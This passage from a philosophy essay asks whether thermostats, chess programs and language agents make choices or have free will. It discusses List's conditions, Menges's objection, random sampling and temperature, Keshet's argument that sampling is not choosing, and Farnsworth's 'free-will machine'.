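| Thermostat set to 20 °C | One can say that it "wants" 20 °C, but its wiring explains its behaviour more simply | None, since any reading below 20 °C turns on the heating | A new setting changes what it does, but the setting need not be a desire |
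| Chess program | Its scores for positions resemble desires | It compares the legal moves, but always plays the one with the highest score | New scores change its moves |
| Language agent repairing a program | Yes, if it represents the code and its task in a stable way | It might change the code, change the test or ask the user | Yes, if changing what it represents changes what it does in a systematic way |

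List denies free will to the thermostat and the chess program because explanations that don't involve choice work at least as well for them. He leaves open whether any current AI system has free will. For language agents, the third condition is the easiest to test. In the rhyming experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the planned word, a fairly high-level state, seems to have made the difference to how the line ended.

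List does not require a system to be unpredictable. For example, he always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict this because they know what he likes. He also does not require consciousness, unlike the integrated-information account of free will. He suggests that a system that acts only when someone prompts it can have free will while it is working, much as a hibernating animal is an agent whose agency is dormant. His conditions do not include a loop or a self-model.

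### Do these conditions admit too much?

List excludes the chess program because we could describe it, without mentioning choice, as a rule that takes each position to the next. But chess has well over 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so nobody could write out the rule position by position. The short version, "play the move with the highest score", mentions the program's goal. List anticipates this reply in a footnote. He also says that a system could qualify if its complexity made other explanations practically infeasible, and many people who play against chess programs face that difficulty. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) thought that beliefs and desires explained the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue, though he called them "skeletal".

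It does not seem absurd to say that a chess program chooses its moves. "Free will" sounds too grand, but List thinks free will comes in degrees and is not sufficient for moral responsibility. The more serious difficulty is that the alternatives he requires can come from details that mean nothing to the agent. A language agent that changes its plan because of a comma has alternatives in his sense, yet sensitivity to wording looked like a defect in the previous section. The causal-control condition helps here, because if commas determine what the agent does, its beliefs and goals do not. But an agent could meet both conditions if its beliefs and desires left several intentions open, and each intention then reliably produced the matching action. Meaningless details would still have opened the alternatives.

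In *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, Menges (2021) makes a similar objection about people. He imagines two physicists, Charlie and Dadi, who each kill a rival to stop her winning the Nobel Prize. They have the same desires, doubts and train of thought. Different physical states could have realised Charlie's desire to win, and some of them would have led him to spare his rival, but only one could have realised Dadi's. On List's account, Charlie could therefore have done otherwise and Dadi could not. Menges finds it implausible that this makes Charlie more blameworthy than Dadi. He also thinks there is an ordinary sense in which even Charlie could not have done otherwise, given his actual physical state. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, goes further with a probabilistic model in which physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at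 the level of agents.

Menges's example counts against using such alternatives to decide whom to blame, but it doesn't refute List's claim that good explanations of behaviour refer to options. However, an explanation can refer to the options an agent compared, as with McAllester's chess program, even if some of them could not have happened. If comparing options is enough for choosing, premise 3 is false when "alternatives" has the meaning that the fixed-mapping argument needs.

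### Picking between two words

Another way to escape the argument is to make the output random. Suppose a woman asks a language model whether to accept a job and wants a one-word answer. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. A program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and prints "yes" if it is below 0.7. If she asks ten separate times, she should expect about seven yeses, and the chance that all ten answers agree is about 3 per cent.

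Most such programs also have a setting called temperature, T, which changes the odds:

chance of "yes" = 0.7^(1/T) / (0.7^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T)).

At a temperature of 1, the chance stays at 0.7. At 0.5 it rises to about 0.84, and at 2 it falls to about 0.60. The temperature changes how often she gets each answer, but not what the model has computed about the job.

The draw is usually not strictly random. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes Christopher Taylor and Dennett's point that a computer's random-number generator produces the same digits each time the computer restarts. If so, the text and the generator's starting state together determine the output, and the system is again a fixed mapping. It would be strange if the model made choices only when the generator was truly random.

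Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that randomness gives a system variation but does not make it the author of what it produces. His main argument concerns moral responsibility:

1. Responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments.
2. Making commitments requires states that mean something to the agent itself, and the ability to regard actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
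4. Models based on transformers lack such states and this ability.
5. So they are not responsible for what they produce.

Keshet illustrates the second premise with a thermometer that shows 22 °C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, not made a mistake. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, because the thought means something to her. Similarly, a person who makes a promise can later recognise that she has kept or broken it.

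### What would make the answer a choice?

Suppose the program draws the random number 0.82 and prints "no". The number has nothing to do with the job, and the forward pass only produced the two probabilities. So neither the draw nor the pass alone looks like a choice to say "no".

However, people also use chance to make decisions. Someone who cannot choose between two equally good flats may toss a coin. The toss is not itself a choice, but she makes one if she agrees to go by the result and then signs the lease. Chance may also play a part inside her head. In the accumulator model described earlier, random fluctuations determine when a person flexes a finger, yet the movement is still intentional. Randomness therefore seems neither to turn a process into a choice nor to prevent it from being one.

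How the probabilities arose and what happens after the draw matter more. If the woman adds that the job pays half her present salary, and the chance of "yes" falls from 0.7 to 0.2, the answer depends on a reason to decline. If the model is part of an agent that then declines the offer, stops looking for flats near the new office and reconsiders only when it learns something relevant, "no" plays the same role as a person's decision. If the agent would defend either word with equal confidence and forget it by the next step, it has hardly decided anything. Researchers can test this by replacing "no" with "yes" and observing what the agent does.

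A system needs memory to hold to the answer, and the text or a saved file can provide it. It needs new information to reconsider the answer, though not necessarily about the results of declining. A system that always printed the more probable word could do both, so the fixed mapping is not an obstacle.

### Does Keshet's description settle the matter?

Keshet would not accept these tests as sufficient. He says that a model may respond to a low salary but does not recognise it as a reason, because statistical correlations govern its behaviour. He also says that free will does not depend on indeterminism, so his objection must be that a statistical process cannot act for reasons, not that the mapping is fixed. But his description of the process does not show this. We can also describe a person's decision to decline a job as electrical activity spreading through neurons, without mentioning reasons,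 and she may still have declined it because of the pay.

Keshet writes that models learn from human text and do not sample their own outputs during training, which is true of the first stage but not of the reinforcement learning that many models go through afterwards. It is also not obvious that a model's states have meaning only for users. On Dretske's theory, training could give a network's states content regardless of how anyone later interpreted them. Keshet follows John Searle and Stevan Harnad in thinking that manipulating symbols is not enough to produce meaning, but this is a substantial philosophical claim, and calling the model an input-output mapping does not prove it.

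His claim that models cannot regard outputs as their own is easier to check. The test with the word "bread" suggests that Claude Opus 4.1 has a narrow and unreliable way of distinguishing what it meant to write from what it did not. This falls well short of being accountable for a promise. Keshet points out that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. An agent with a lasting memory might be able to reconcile them, but only if it treated the earlier statement as a commitment and not just as more text.

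Keshet could be right about responsibility and models could still make choices. A dog can choose between two bowls of food without being responsible for its choice. List makes the same distinction when he says that great apes have free will but not the capacity for moral responsibility.

### Farnsworth's free-will machine

Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, takes a position between List's and Keshet's. He borrows List's account of alternatives and does not require consciousness, but he wants more than a useful explanation. A system with free will must select among its options by a process that is not random, using a goal generated within itself. His "free-will machine" would do this in a cycle:

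1. It represents its own state and its surroundings, and lists the responses open to it.
2. It predicts what would happen to it after each response.
3. It selects the future that best serves its goal.
4. It carries out the response, which changes its state, and starts again.

The machine needs a self-model and some memory, and the last step gives it a loop through the world. The first three steps could still form a fixed mapping from the machine's present state to its response. Farnsworth also requires at least two levels of goals for what he calls deep free will. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has only one level, because it cannot adjust how it searches to suit a plan of its own. A person who wants to drink a bottle of whisky, thinks of the consequences and decides against it has at least two.

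Farnsworth thinks computers could already do most of this. In his view, robots lack free will because, unlike bacterial cells, they do not build themselves. A Mars rover depends on people for its materials, program and goals, so he regards it as an extension of them, like a very sophisticated hammer. It seems to him that the rover and its design team together do meet the condition.

Farnsworth admits that no agent sets its own highest goal. He says natural selection gave organisms theirs, including human beings. If a goal can belong to a person who did not choose it, a robot is not disqualified just because engineers supplied its goal. Farnsworth therefore has to rely on the claim that only a system that builds itself has a self that can choose. That may be a good reason to deny that the robot is alive, but it is less clear why a machine that compares several routes and takes the safest one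 has not chosen it.
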